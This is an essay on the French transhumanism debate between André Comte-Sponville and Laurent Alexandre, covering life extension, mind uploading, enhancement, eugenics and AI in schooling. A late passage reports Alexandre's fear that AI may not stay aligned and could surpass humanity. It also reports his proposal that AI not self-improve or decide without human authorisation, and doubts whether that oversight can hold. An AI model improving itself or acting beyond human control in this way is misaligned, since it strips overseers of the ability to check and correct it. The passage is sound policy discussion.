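# André Comte-Sponville and Laurent Alexandre on transhumanism and artificial intelligence

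## The two men and the record of their exchanges

André Comte-Sponville and Laurent Alexandre are French writers who disagree about transhumanism, the project of using science and technology to extend human physical and mental capacities beyond their present limits. Comte-Sponville, a philosopher, argues that people should accept their limits and learn to live well within them. Alexandre, a surgeon who became an internet entrepreneur and then an essayist, expects medicine and computing to delay ageing and death. Each has made his case mostly in his own books, articles and talks. They have also debated face to face at least once, but the only known account of that debate comes from Comte-Sponville.

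Comte-Sponville studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris and took his doctorate at Panthéon-Sorbonne University. He is a philosophical materialist, meaning he holds that everything that exists, including thought, is matter or a product of matter. Speakers Academy's *André Comte-Sponville* (2018), a lecture agency's profile, lists Epicurus, Montaigne and Spinoza as his favourite authors and quotes him calling himself a "non-dogmatic and faithful atheist". In *L'esprit de l'athéisme* (2006), he explained that he is non-dogmatic because he believes there is no God but does not claim to know it, and faithful because he remains loyal to moral values that reached him through a religious tradition. He has also served as director general of the Institut Diderot, a think tank that hosts lectures on the future of subjects ranging from oil to the French left and publishes them as booklets.

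Alexandre trained as a surgeon and urologist. According to the biographical note to his *Le recul de la mort*, he also holds degrees from Sciences Po, HEC and ENA, three schools that train much of France's political, business and administrative elite. He co-founded the French health website Doctissimo with Claude Malhuret. In 2011 he published *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death"), an essay on how biotechnology will change human life and its length. His more recent work deals with artificial intelligence (AI) and the state. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he speaks as co-author of a book about AI and France's 2027 presidential election.

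### Transhumanism, posthumanism and enhancement

French writers use the vocabulary of this debate loosely, as Comte-Sponville has complained. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, who lectured on the subject at the Institut Diderot, tries to clarify the terms in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023), starting with their prefixes. "Trans" suggests a transition, so a transhumanist looks for signs that present-day humans are turning into enhanced ones. "Post" suggests what comes afterwards, so posthumanism is the hope or forecast that enhancement will end in a different kind of being that replaces humanity. In his foreword to the booklet, Comte-Sponville lists three forms this successor might take: a cyborg with a body full of electronics, a "bionic" being with a modified genome, or a program with no body at all.

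The words "transhumanist" and "posthumanist" overlap in practice. Besnier counts transhumanists as posthumanists insofar as they intend to bring about the break with present humanity that many of them call the Singularity. He finds the pure posthumanists among philosophers, science-fiction authors and visionaries. In 1999, Besnier encountered an older, academic sense of "posthumanism" in a lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Sloterdijk argued that European humanism had depended on books and on letters between people who read the same ones, and that a digital age needed another system of values. Posthumanism in this sense concerns a change of morality, and someone could support it without wanting to alter human genes.

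Transhumanists pin most of their hopes on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, abbreviated as NBIC. The convergence matters to the argument because no single field could deliver the whole programme. The abbreviation comes from a report to the US government that Besnier dates to 2003 and describes as the movement's breviary. In his examples, nanomedicine would use tiny robots to find and destroy tumours, biotechnology provides gene editing with CRISPR-Cas9, computing would transfer a mind to silicon, and brain science would end suffering by acting on the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. An earlier Institut Diderot booklet with a lecture by Olivier Rey, *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), adds robotics and AI to the list.

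Enhancement is the use of medicine or technology to exceed normal human capacities rather than to restore lost health. At Besnier's lecture, Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, objected that with his hip prosthesis, glasses, implants and stents he already felt like an enhanced man without being a transhumanist. Besnier answered that Hannoun was a repaired man. An artificial hip restores a capacity that humans normally have. Using gene editing to give someone a bat's echolocation would be enhancement, because no human being has ever had that capacity.

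Besnier allowed that a pacemaker comes closer to the line because it works on its own inside the body, but he still counted it as repair because it only keeps an existing mechanism going. He also thought the line was under pressure. Doctors now talk of repairing where they used to talk of treating, he said, and repairing a deficiency can become an occasion for adding something new. His test works well for hips and echolocation, but its implications for a drug that slows ageing are less clear. Growing old is normal for the species, yet doctors already treat much of what it does to the body as disease.

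### The debate that Comte-Sponville recalls

The Institut Diderot published Besnier's lecture in May 2023, with a foreword by Comte-Sponville and the audience's questions. During the questions, Comte-Sponville told the audience about a debate he had once had with Alexandre. He gave no date or place, but he mentioned that Alexandre had already published *La mort de la mort*, so the debate must have taken place between 2011 and the spring of 2023.

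As Comte-Sponville tells it in Besnier's booklet, Alexandre was explaining that people were not going to die any more. Comte-Sponville replied that this was idiotic, because whatever progress medicine makes, fire, drowning or a bullet in the head would still kill him. Alexandre, "pushed to his last defences" in Comte-Sponville's phrase, answered that the only way to be truly immortal was to dematerialise. When Comte-Sponville asked what that meant, Alexandre replied, by this account, that one takes the program in a person's brain, turns it into digital files and puts them on the cloud, and the person is immortal. The story stops there, so it is not known whether Comte-Sponville replied or anyone else joined in.

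The objection separates two claims that the title of Alexandre's book combines. One is that medicine could stop people from dying of old age and disease. The other is that people could stop dying altogether. Radical life extension, which means lengthening human life far beyond the longest spans now known by slowing or reversing ageing, would make the first claim true and leave the second false. A person who never aged but ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident every year would live for about a thousand years on average and would still die. For immortality, Alexandre needed a person who could survive the destruction of the body, which a digital copy of the mind is meant to make possible. Besnier's lecture presents this idea, usually called mind uploading, as the transhumanists' fallback in case the present body cannot be preserved.

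Comte-Sponville told the story from memory, in Alexandre's absence, to an audience at a lecture against posthumanism, and he used it to lead up to a criticism. The remark about last defences is an opponent's description. Alexandre may have meant the cloud as a distant speculation or half in jest, and a summary this short would not show which. No recording, transcript or press report of the debate has been found, though newspaper and broadcasting archives may hold one. Besnier, who knows Alexandre's views well, was not surprised by the account and said he had little to add, since all transhumanists say the same. His reaction makes it more credible that Alexandre defended uploading, but it does not confirm the wording or order of the exchange.

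Comte-Sponville then asked Besnier whether transhumanism was not, at its core, a kind of hatred of the body, and therefore of death, of finitude and even of sex, since nobody chooses the sex they are born with. He compared this to gender transition, which Claude Habib had discussed in an earlier talk at the institute, and saw the same refusal of the body in the wish to choose one's gender. Besnier did not take up the comparison.

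### What else the 2023 booklet records

The lecture also connected the two men's views indirectly. Near the beginning, Besnier named Alexandre as someone with whom he had "often debated", and as an example of those who present the posthuman future as inevitable. In Alexandre's view, people either board the train of AI or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". Besnier disputed that this future was inevitable. He thought posthumanism probably did have a future, at least as an idea that guides research, and pointed to Calico, Google's company for research on ageing, and Neuralink, Elon Musk's company for connecting brains to machines. But he did not think that future desirable. In the foreword, Comte-Sponville sided with Besnier and pleaded for a "humanism of finitude", one that accepts human limits. He did not mention Alexandre there, so he was answering a position that Alexandre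 shares with others rather than replying to Alexandre himself.

Comte-Sponville spoke on two further matters during the questions. The first arose when the journalist Ariel Kyrou objected that Besnier had lumped transhumanists together with ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers. Kyrou said that the ecologists take limits seriously, while the transhumanists want to abolish them. Comte-Sponville agreed that the two camps were opposed, and described transhumanists as extreme technophiles and many ecologists as "unfortunately" technophobes. His regret suggests that he is not hostile to technology, although he rejects transhumanism. He also thought the two camps shared an antihumanism. In his view, radical ecologists want humanity to disappear because it is wrecking the planet, and posthumanists are glad that it will make way for something better.

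The other matter was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, in November 2022. A magazine had asked Comte-Sponville for an article about it, and he had asked ChatGPT to write the article. He said the result was very flat but not stupid, and that an editor would have thought him short of inspiration that day. He then had it write a love poem, which he thought was neither a masterpiece nor absurd. This troubled him because, in his view, ChatGPT has no consciousness and so can neither read nor write, yet it does the work.

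Besnier had said in his lecture discussion that such programs deal in signals and not in signs, and he now explained the difference. A sign invites another sign in return, as a remark does in conversation, while a signal calls for a reaction, as a red light does. He argued that ChatGPT calculates the probability that one word will follow another, and that its output only looks like a contribution to a dialogue. This describes how the program produces text, but it leaves Comte-Sponville's puzzle largely unsolved, since he had already granted that the program had no conscious mind and wanted to know how it could do the work without one.

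Comte-Sponville returned briefly to transhumanism the following year, in a foreword to *La vieillesse en 2050* (Lemaitre, 2024), a booklet by Jean-Marc Lemaitre, who had lectured at the institute on the medicine of longevity. He wrote that medical advances would not spare us from dying, "whatever certain transhumanists think", but should allow people to live better and longer. He remembers making the same point about death to Alexandre, but in the foreword he named no one and welcomed longer lives.

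### Alexandre's book with Besnier

Readers who want to see Alexandre argue at length with a philosopher whose views are broadly similar to Comte-Sponville's have to turn to *Les robots font-ils l'amour ? Le transhumanisme en 12 questions* ("Do robots make love? Transhumanism in 12 questions"), which he and Besnier published in 2016. In their jointly signed preface, they call the book a quarrel and a firm debate, of the kind that the ancient Greeks practised for the good of their democracy, and hope that it will enliven public discussion of NBIC. The first of the twelve questions is whether the human species ought to be improved. It is followed by a quotation from the physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote in 1865 that one could set no limit to the power over nature that experimental science might bring.

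The book is the fullest printed debate of this kind, and it has an advantage over Comte-Sponville's anecdote because Alexandre put his name to it. It cannot replace a debate with Comte-Sponville, however. Besnier reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In his 2023 lecture he draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1950s about the shame people feel before the perfection of the things they manufacture. He also compares transhumanists to the Gnostics of early Christianity, who believed that a clumsy or malicious god had botched the creation and that knowledge would prepare its repair. Besnier is less patient with Alexandre than Comte-Sponville, who says he asked Alexandre how the immortality was supposed to work. Besnier recalls that when someone told Alexandre they did not want to be immortal, Alexandre replied that this proved they were depressed. Besnier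 asked his audience what one could do with arguments like that.

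## Alexandre's case for longer lives and enhanced minds

In his longer arguments for enhancement, Alexandre starts with illness and turns to immortality later. His opening example in his book with Besnier, *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), is age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the centre of the retina. By his figures, more than a million French people already had it and one in three would get it. He expected electronic implants, stem cells and gene therapy to treat it better and better. He asked why anyone should do without them, and Besnier agreed that nobody should.

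The example combines the NBIC fields whose convergence Alexandre had described in *La mort de la mort*. An artificial retina needs electronics, growing a new retina from stem cells needs biology, and reading a patient's genome needs computing, so progress in one field makes the others more useful. He pointed out that the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen three-million-fold in ten years.

Alexandre thought that medicine would move from repair to enhancement within a few decades and that the line between them would fade. He said that vaccinated people are already enhanced. Engineers who can build a retina that restores normal sight can presumably build one that exceeds it, and he asked whether anyone in 2080 would imprison a blind person for wanting the better one.

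The vaccine is a good example for him, because people accept it to avoid disease and hardly think of it as enhancement. The question about prison is weaker. A government can refuse to license or pay for a device without punishing patients, as governments do with drugs. Alexandre would probably reply that customers will go elsewhere. He told Besnier that some territory would always welcome people who wanted a more intelligent dog, and that society would then have to deal with something already done, as it had with couples who used surrogate mothers abroad.

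### How long he expects people to live

If people accept each treatment because it relieves some particular suffering, the treatments add up, and lives become much longer without anyone having voted for it. In *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, an interview with the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin from some time after 2013, Alexandre said people would gain "a few decades" of life by 2050. He thought that living to 200 would "soon be commonplace" and that some people now alive might reach a thousand, but he gave no year for either. The headline of a July 2014 magazine interview attributed to him the claim that the person who will live a thousand years is already alive. That November, CosmeticOBS's *Are whistleblowers just utopians?* (2014) quoted him as saying that people would choose between living 80 to 90 years as "humans 1.0" and living 200 to 300 as "trans-humans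 2.0" with partly or wholly rebuilt bodies.

He supported these forecasts by observing that someone who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death, because life expectancy keeps rising. But a gain of three months a year would add only nine years between 2014 and 2050, and would take almost five centuries to raise life expectancy from 80 to 200. His forecasts therefore depend on technology making the rise much faster. He accepts this. When researchers argued that human life has a ceiling, he agreed that there was one at about 120 years and said, in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une étude absurde, selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, that the question was whether NBIC would break through it.

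### Keeping up with machines

Alexandre's second argument concerns intelligence and does not depend on anyone wanting to live longer. Nicolas Miailhe interviewed him about it in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics* (2018), shortly after Alexandre published *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences", 2017). Alexandre said that intelligence will be the source of every kind of power, and that AI will make it cheap while human intelligence remains expensive. He said the least talented people will fall behind, and he did not think democracy could survive the gap.

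One popular answer is to divide the work, so that machines process the data and people look after each other. Alexandre recognised this as David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even when one of them is better at everything. He granted that the division makes sense for a single business, but called it suicidal for humanity as a whole. He thought it unlikely that AI would always stay aligned with human beings, and people who had specialised in kindness could not then defend themselves. The objection has some force, because Ricardo's law describes the gains from trade and offers the weaker party no protection if the stronger one stops trading.

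Alexandre also did not expect schools to close the gap. In a 2023 essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he wrote that it takes thirty years to produce a radiologist and a few hours to educate an AI. He cited France's decision to halve the size of first-year primary classes in its poorest districts, which had reduced the share of pupils in severe difficulty from 40 to 37 per cent in French and from 40 to 34 per cent in mathematics. He also wrote that DNA determines more than half of a person's intelligence. He concluded that education would become a "branch of medicine" from 2040. Specialists would first adapt teaching to each child's brain and then adapt the brain itself, either electronically or by selecting and modifying embryos.

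This evidence supports weaker conclusions than Alexandre draws from it. Researchers measured a modest gain from the smaller classes, but he offered no comparable measurement for embryo selection or brain implants. The genetic share of intelligence describes why people differ under present conditions, and it does not determine how much everyone could gain from better ones. Alexandre's own book contains an example of such a gain. In *La Guerre des Intelligences*, a review of the book for a medical journal, Luc Picard (2018) reports Alexandre's remark that installing latrines would raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling, because it protects children's brains from infectious disease.

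The warning about "chimpanzees of the future" that Besnier attributes to Alexandre sums up this second argument. The phrase is older than Alexandre's debates with Comte-Sponville. *Entretien avec Le Comptoir* (2018), an interview with Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to transhumanism, traces it to the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who told *Libération* in 2002 that people who refused enhancement would form a subspecies. Alexandre has his own version of the warning. According to Picard, he feared that the minimum IQ needed to compete with AI would rise considerably from the 2030s. He expected humanity to split in two, with the "Amish of intelligence", who refuse enhancement, remaining a minority.

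This can happen without coercion, because each family that enhances its children raises the standard that other children must meet. Countries face the same pressure. In his book with Besnier, Alexandre cited a survey in which 13 per cent of French people approved of raising children's IQ by intervening before birth, compared with 38 per cent of Indians and 39 per cent of Chinese. He said that countries that practised eugenics would quickly become the masters. The dilemma assumes that the techniques work and give a large advantage. Otherwise, a family or country that declines them loses little.

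### What he forecasts and what he wants

Alexandre puts both forecasts and recommendations in the future tense, so his forecasts are easy to mistake for recommendations. He forecasts that parents will choose their embryos. He also told *Le Quotidien du Médecin* that within fifteen or twenty years doctors would sign prescriptions written by machines. He meant this as a warning, and called the technology companies "barbarians" who would take over medical power. In *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*, he also warned that AI could open the way to a "neurotechnological totalitarian state" and that it favours authoritarian governments.

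Alexandre supports what he calls the culture of innovation, and in Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare* he hoped that AI would give everyone the standard of care that patients can now get only through personal contacts. Above all, he wants governments to spread intelligence as they once spread vaccination and hygiene. In the 2023 essay he called a universal basic income a nightmare that would warehouse people whom ChatGPT had overtaken, and wrote that brain development should be universal instead. He asked whether French intellectuals had any moral right to forbid poorer families to raise their babies' IQ. By then he was recommending enhancement, at least while richer families or other countries had it.

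The geneticist Axel Kahn rejected the distinction. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste* quotes him calling Alexandre an ardent champion of transhumanism and a "propagandist". In April 2018, Kahn and twenty other researchers published an article in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's statements about the heritability of intelligence.

### The charge of eugenics

Critics of enhancement often call it eugenics, and Alexandre mostly accepts the word. He debated the subject with Jean-Marie Le Méné, president of the Fondation Lejeune, in *Le Figaro Magazine* in December 2017, and with the biologist Jacques Testart in the weekly *La Vie* in June 2018. The bioethics news site Gènéthique summarized both debates in English. According to its summary, Alexandre told Le Méné, "Yes, transhumanists are eugenists," and said they want to select and modify embryos to create babies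 who can hold their own against AI.

Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) reports that Alexandre distinguished "negative" eugenics, which means examining an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it, from "positive" eugenics, which means choosing among several embryos or altering their DNA. Testart replied that embryo selection does both at once, and he seems to be right about the practice. A clinic that tests one embryo for one fatal disease is only deciding whether to exclude it, but a clinic that can implant only one of ten embryos must also choose which one it prefers.

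Alexandre had made a similar point to Besnier two years earlier. He said that France was already on a "eugenic slide", since by his figure 97 per cent of Down's syndrome pregnancies were terminated, although people with the condition are gentle and do not suffer. If parents accept this for Down's syndrome, he asked, why would they refuse it for the thousands of other conditions that a blood test on the mother would soon detect? He called the return of eugenics a political bomb that had gone unnoticed, and said he was sorry about it. His defence against the charge is that society committed itself before the transhumanists arrived. This may explain why people will go further, but it does not justify it, and someone who regrets the first step could just as well conclude that it was a mistake.

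Both opponents also disputed his claim that the outcome was inevitable. When Alexandre told Le Méné that the triumph of AI was "unavoidable", Le Méné answered that such predictions were paper tigers and that the real danger was the sale of human life for profit. Testart thought that a country that fell behind in a race towards disaster might have a better chance of surviving. He wanted the United Nations to organise citizens' conventions to set legally binding limits. Alexandre doubted that politics could keep up. He said that Western governments think fifteen days ahead, China's government fifty years and the big technology companies a thousand years. He said that science creates as many problems as it solves, but he did not think anyone could stop it.

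Another of his arguments for inevitability is that moral objections do not last. In *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, an interview in Revue Politique et Parlementaire from around the end of 2023, he said that people change their ethics as they change their shirts. His example was North American doctors who had once performed lobotomies on adolescents with the approval of their profession. But the example counts against his argument, because doctors gave up a technique they already had, which suggests that a change of ethics can end a practice as well as permit one.

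### Studying with AI and governing it

In that interview Alexandre expected AI to overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days at most, or between late 2026 and mid-2029. The podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he went further in a January 2025 talk, forecasting that human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of AI's within a decade. This forecast is hard to interpret because IQ, the measure he usually uses, ranks people against one another and has no zero from which to count multiples.

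The shorter timetable creates a problem for his second argument. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would turn eighteen in about 2045, long after machines had overtaken humans, and the medical schooling he forecast for 2040 would also come too late for today's students. Implants for adults might arrive sooner, but he has had to find something young people can do in the meantime, without surgery. He proposes it in *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), published with the essayist Olivier Babeau in 2025. Nicolas de Pape, in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, summarises the proposal as self-teaching, very short courses and a fluent command of several AI systems. Alexandre told de Pape that universities were sending the young to the slaughter, and that if he were eighteen he would found a start-up at once.

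On Europe 1 radio that October, Alexandre said ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. The essay *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?* objects that he could judge its answers only because he had a long education without it. The essay supports this with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 54 adults wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Of those who used ChatGPT, 83 per cent could not accurately recall what they had written minutes before, against 10 per cent of those who worked unaided. People who began unaided and received ChatGPT for the last session did well with it. The sample was small and included no schoolchildren, but the result fits the objection better than Alexandre's advice, since it favours learning to do the work first.

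In his latest book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), Alexandre turns from students to the state. In *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, published on 10 November 2026, Jérôme Colombain (2026) reported Alexandre's forecast that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027. In a fuller version of the interview, Alexandre says "nearly all". He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work, to arrive while France's next president is in office. He therefore wants to replace ministers, prefects, ambassadors and senior civil servants who do not understand AI.

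When Colombain asked whether AI would manage the transition better than people, Alexandre said that, rationally speaking, it might well govern better than politicians, as it already treats some patients better than doctors do. But he thought that giving it power would be extremely dangerous, because it could become an intelligent species far superior to humanity. He proposed that AI should not improve itself without human control or take decisions without human authorisation.

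These limits are compatible with his belief that AI is unavoidable if the belief concerns the technology and the limits concern its use. No government could have prevented the car, but governments still require drivers to have a licence. His reason for the belief, however, counts against his first limit. He told Miailhe that competition between companies and between states makes it impossible to halt research. The same competition should defeat the limit, because a company that let its AI improve itself freely would gain on one that did not. Regulation by one region would not help, by his own account, since he has called the European Union's AI Act an immense gift to American companies.

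Alexandre could answer that the limits must apply to everyone. He told Miailhe that regulating AI would be a crucial challenge for international law, and he told Le Méné that enhancement needed international rules to stop "transhumanist nomadism", in which people travel to wherever the law is loosest. But his case for inevitability is weaker if the great powers can agree to restrain self-improvement and check each other's compliance, because they might also be able to agree to slow AI down.

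The second limit is easier for a single country to adopt, because a government can require a human signature in its own ministries whatever its rivals do. But the signature might not mean much. Alexandre himself predicted that doctors would go on signing prescriptions after they could no longer compete with the machines that wrote them. A president who authorised a superintelligence's proposals without being able to check them would be in the same position.

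## Comte-Sponville's case for accepting human limits

Alexandre worries about who will control the machines, whereas Comte-Sponville asks what people should want from technology. He does so most fully in his five-page foreword to Besnier's 2023 booklet. The foreword never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It describes transhumanism as a plan that could use technology to change both the human condition, by eradicating disease, disability, old age and death, and human nature, by producing a new species. Comte-Sponville does not develop this distinction, but his argument depends on it, because doctors have been altering the human condition for centuries and he does not want them to stop.

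### Who would decide what is better

Comte-Sponville treats the hope for a successor to humanity as an old idea with new technical content. He quotes the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in which Friedrich Nietzsche's prophet announces the overman (*Übermensch*) and teaches that man exists only to be surpassed. The prophet says the overman will look on man as man looks on the ape, with derision or painful shame. When Alexandre warns about the "chimpanzees of the future", he too invites living people to see themselves through the eyes of a being that does not yet exist, although Comte-Sponville does not make this comparison.

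Comte-Sponville expects someone to ask "why not", if the change is for the better. He asks in reply who will decide and by which values, especially if people must overturn all of them, as Nietzsche wanted. He also asks who will benefit if this requires what Nietzsche called "a new species of philosophers and leaders".

He leaves the questions open, but they raise a real difficulty. Patients can judge a treatment by values they already hold and can say afterwards whether it helped. People could do neither with a species that replaced them, because it would judge by its own values and those who had made way for it would be gone.

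The questions are much weaker objections to modest enhancements. Nearly everyone would count sharper eyesight at seventy as an improvement, and the person who sees better gets the benefit. Someone must also decide what to forbid, as Alexandre implied when he challenged French intellectuals' right to do so.

Comte-Sponville accepts that today's posthumanists owe less to Nietzsche than to rapid progress in science. He describes their project as a new kind of eugenics, which he would "gladly" call cybereugenics (*cybereugénisme*). He uses the word once without defining it, but in context it means the technological remaking of the human species. The older eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and several governments sterilised people by force. Parents who choose an embryo and adults who buy an implant act without that coercion, so the word gets some of its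 force from past abuses that may not be repeated. But they would still have to rank some human traits above others, which brings back his question about values. Alexandre, in separate texts, accepts the word "eugenics" for embryo selection, so the name alone will not persuade him that the practice is wrong.

In the foreword, Comte-Sponville also endorses Besnier's claim that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment, because they want a rupture rather than progress that would preserve humanity's chances, and he adds that their project would have frightened Diderot. The historical claim is plausible for transhumanists who want to replace humanity, but doubtful for those who want longer lives. The Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet expected average lifespan to grow with no limit that anyone could specify, though he said people would not become immortal. Comte-Sponville's own view of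 longevity is close to this.

### What is left of Montaigne's objection

Comte-Sponville takes his main argument from Michel de Montaigne's *Essays*. Montaigne quotes Seneca's exclamation that man is a vile and abject thing unless he rises above humanity, and calls this a good saying and a useful wish, but an absurd one. Montaigne says it is "impossible and monstrous" to make the handful bigger than the fist or the armful bigger than the arm, or to hope to stride further than our legs can reach.

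Montaigne calls rising above humanity both impossible and monstrous, which are separate objections. He considers it impossible in the way that a hand cannot hold more than a handful. Engineers can get round this by building a bigger hand, and Comte-Sponville concedes that "impossible" is less and less true. He says it is for us to decide whether the result would be monstrous. Individuals must decide this as a matter of morality, and societies through politics and law, "if possible" on a world scale.

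This concession makes Comte-Sponville's case harder to defend. If nobody could surpass humanity, nobody would need to forbid it, but once it becomes feasible, its opponents have to persuade people not to do it. Montaigne himself allowed one exception, writing a few lines after the quoted passage that man will rise if God lends him a hand. Comte-Sponville, an atheist, leaves this out of his quotation. Without God, only human beings could raise humanity above itself, and they may soon have the means to do so.

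His appeal to morality, politics and law follows a scheme from his earlier book *Le capitalisme est-il moral ?* ("Is capitalism moral?", 2004), although the foreword does not cite it. The book divides social life into four orders: science, technology and the economy; law and politics; morality; and love, which he calls the ethical order. The first order concerns what is possible, and nothing in it gives anyone a reason not to do what is possible. A biologist can explain how to alter an embryo but cannot determine from biology whether to do it. Limits must therefore come from outside the first order, through laws and conscience.

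If the scheme is right, Alexandre could be correct that engineers and companies will not stop by themselves, but wrong to conclude that nobody can stop them. However, Comte-Sponville does not explain how governments would agree on a worldwide limit. In his foreword to Gaspard Koenig's *Nature et liberté en 2050*, the text of a November 2024 lecture on ecology, he admits a similar gap, counting himself among those who have no credible political strategy for the changes Koenig wants.

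### The humanism of finitude

Comte-Sponville ends the 2023 foreword by pleading for a "humanism of finitude". He wants people to understand, in another phrase of Montaigne's, that nothing is so fine and legitimate as to play the man "well and duly". He does not want to surpass man, still less to abolish him. He calls this outlook true humanism and the opposite of barbarism, including barbarism that passes for science. He agrees with Besnier that it would restore respect for human vulnerability and preserve the unity of the species. He does not say what playing the man well involves, but some of his other texts help clarify it.

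The most useful is his foreword to Michel Desmurget's *La lecture en 2050* (2026), based on a lecture that Desmurget, a neuroscientist, gave in May 2024. Comte-Sponville thought the lecture was perhaps the most important he had introduced for the institute. He describes reading as a technology, invented some 5,000 years ago, that the human brain was not made for. Reading changes the brain's structure and makes it perform better, but only in proportion to the time and effort the reader puts in. He adds that people with 1,000 words at their disposal do not have the same thoughts, or even the same feelings, as people with 20,000.

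This looks very much like enhancement, because the technology takes people beyond what their brains could do unaided. Comte-Sponville wants every child to have it, so accepting human limits, as he understands it, cannot mean staying as nature made us. He seems to care that readers change through their own activity. He writes that downloading all the world's literature to your phone will transform you less than reading a single masterpiece.

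Alexandre could ask why anyone should prefer the slow method if an implant gave the same understanding. Comte-Sponville would probably answer that understanding comes from effort and cannot be gained without it. That is true of every method now in use, but he would need a further argument if an implant ever gave people understanding without the effort.

His bluntest remark about AI, also in the foreword to Desmurget, is that people should not count on it to save the planet or to overcome natural stupidity, which he calls just a lack of culture or savagery. His only support for the prediction about the planet is his belief that the energy transition needs intellectual resources that only reading can supply. His point about stupidity is better supported, since people do not become knowledgeable by owning a device that can answer their questions, and it fits his earlier unease about ChatGPT.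 He mentions AI only in passing in the forewords.

Finitude also includes death. In the 2023 foreword, Comte-Sponville asks what is left for us to hope for and has the posthumanists answer in chorus, "The end of the human". He recommends less hope, and in a magazine interview with Hélène Fresnel, *André Compte-Sponville* (2023), he argued for a *gai désespoir*, or cheerful despair. By despair he means living without hope, rather than misery, because someone who has stopped waiting for another life can attend to this one. In a similar line quoted by the bookseller Nextory, apparently about the philosopher Marcel Conche, he praises thinking about the infinite "without devaluing finitude". Immortality would have little appeal for someone with this outlook, even if engineers could achieve it.

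### The objection from medical progress

One objection to Comte-Sponville's case is that doctors have always moved human limits, so the fact that people are finite does not show where medicine should stop. His own foreword to Lemaitre contains figures that support this objection. He notes that at the start of the eighteenth century, life expectancy in France was 25 years and half of all children died before they were ten. Life expectancy reached 45 in 1900 and has risen by about twenty years since 1946. Nobody, he writes, will claim that things were better before. But a humanist of 1700 could have called those early deaths part of the human condition and urged parents to accept them.

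Comte-Sponville welcomes research on ageing, which makes the objection harder for him to answer. Lemaitre had proposed that doctors treat ageing as a disease. Comte-Sponville calls the natural reply, that disease is a departure from the normal and growing old is normal, a "false" certainty. He recalls General de Gaulle's remark that old age is a shipwreck, and says that preventing the shipwreck is a legitimate aim of medicine. This makes it hard for him to use Besnier's distinction between repair and enhancement to argue against a drug that slows ageing.

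He also does not appeal to a sacred natural order, as some religious critics of enhancement do. In the foreword to Koenig, he writes that nature is not God and does not care about us, which is why we must care for it. He criticises people who idolise nature, and he distinguishes scientific progress from "the blind reign of technosciences". He does not expect humanity to last for ever, noting that it has little chance of surviving the sun's final explosion in some four billion years.

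The best reply his texts support is that people have to choose where to stop, because biology sets no stopping point. He can accept treatments that improve the human condition while opposing projects to replace human nature, and he can ask who would benefit from each proposal. He need not prove that his choice is right. In a 1997 conversation published as Sébastien Charles's *André Comte-Sponville ou l'art de l'entre-deux* (1998), he said that philosophy is a reflection on knowledge and that its arguments never amount to proofs. His 2023 statement that he would "plead" for the humanism of finitude fits this view.

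The reply works well at the extremes, because a woman who avoids dementia is still a woman and a program without a body would be something else. It gives much less guidance about heritable genetic changes or lives of 200 years. A country where most people reach eighty might have seemed almost as strange to a French villager in 1700 as one where most people reach 200 seems now. If a treatment let everyone live to 200 in good health, Comte-Sponville would have trouble explaining why it was less welcome than the gains he has already praised.

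In interviews during the first Covid-19 lockdown in 2020, Comte-Sponville objected to making health the highest value, an outlook he called "panmedicalism". He argued that health is a good, something to wish for, while justice, courage and love are values, which deserve admiration. He was discussing the epidemic, but the argument also applies to longevity. It would let him welcome a longer life and still refuse to sacrifice freedom or justice to obtain one. This limits what a government may do to prolong lives but does not set a maximum lifespan.

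The unity of the species may be his most practical test. A treatment might divide humanity if only the rich could buy it, but not if it were offered to everyone. In the foreword to Lemaitre, he says that keeping longevity medicine from becoming a privilege of the rich is a political problem rather than a medical one, which makes it more important. Dominique Lecourt, a previous director general of the Institut Diderot, had raised the same worry in his foreword to the institute's 2020 booklet on transhumanism, asking what would become of people who could not afford an implant. But Lecourt also thought that ethics should involve exploring new ways of being, not just setting prohibitions.

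This test does not rule out everything Comte-Sponville dislikes. If governments made brain development universal, as Alexandre wants, everyone would change together and the species would remain united. Comte-Sponville would then have to return to his question about values and ask why societies should prize intelligence, of all human qualities, enough to redesign children for it.

### Could a materialist deny that machines think?

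Comte-Sponville has said that ChatGPT has no consciousness. His forewords leave open whether some other machine could be conscious, so any answer must be inferred from his materialism. If thought is a product of matter, then a brain is matter that thinks, and that claim doesn't rule out other matter thinking too. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can deny that machines have one, but Comte-Sponville cannot use that argument. He told Charles that he had done specialist work on Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century physician who wrote *L'Homme machine* ("Man a machine"). If human beings are machines, as that title has it, then a machine can think.

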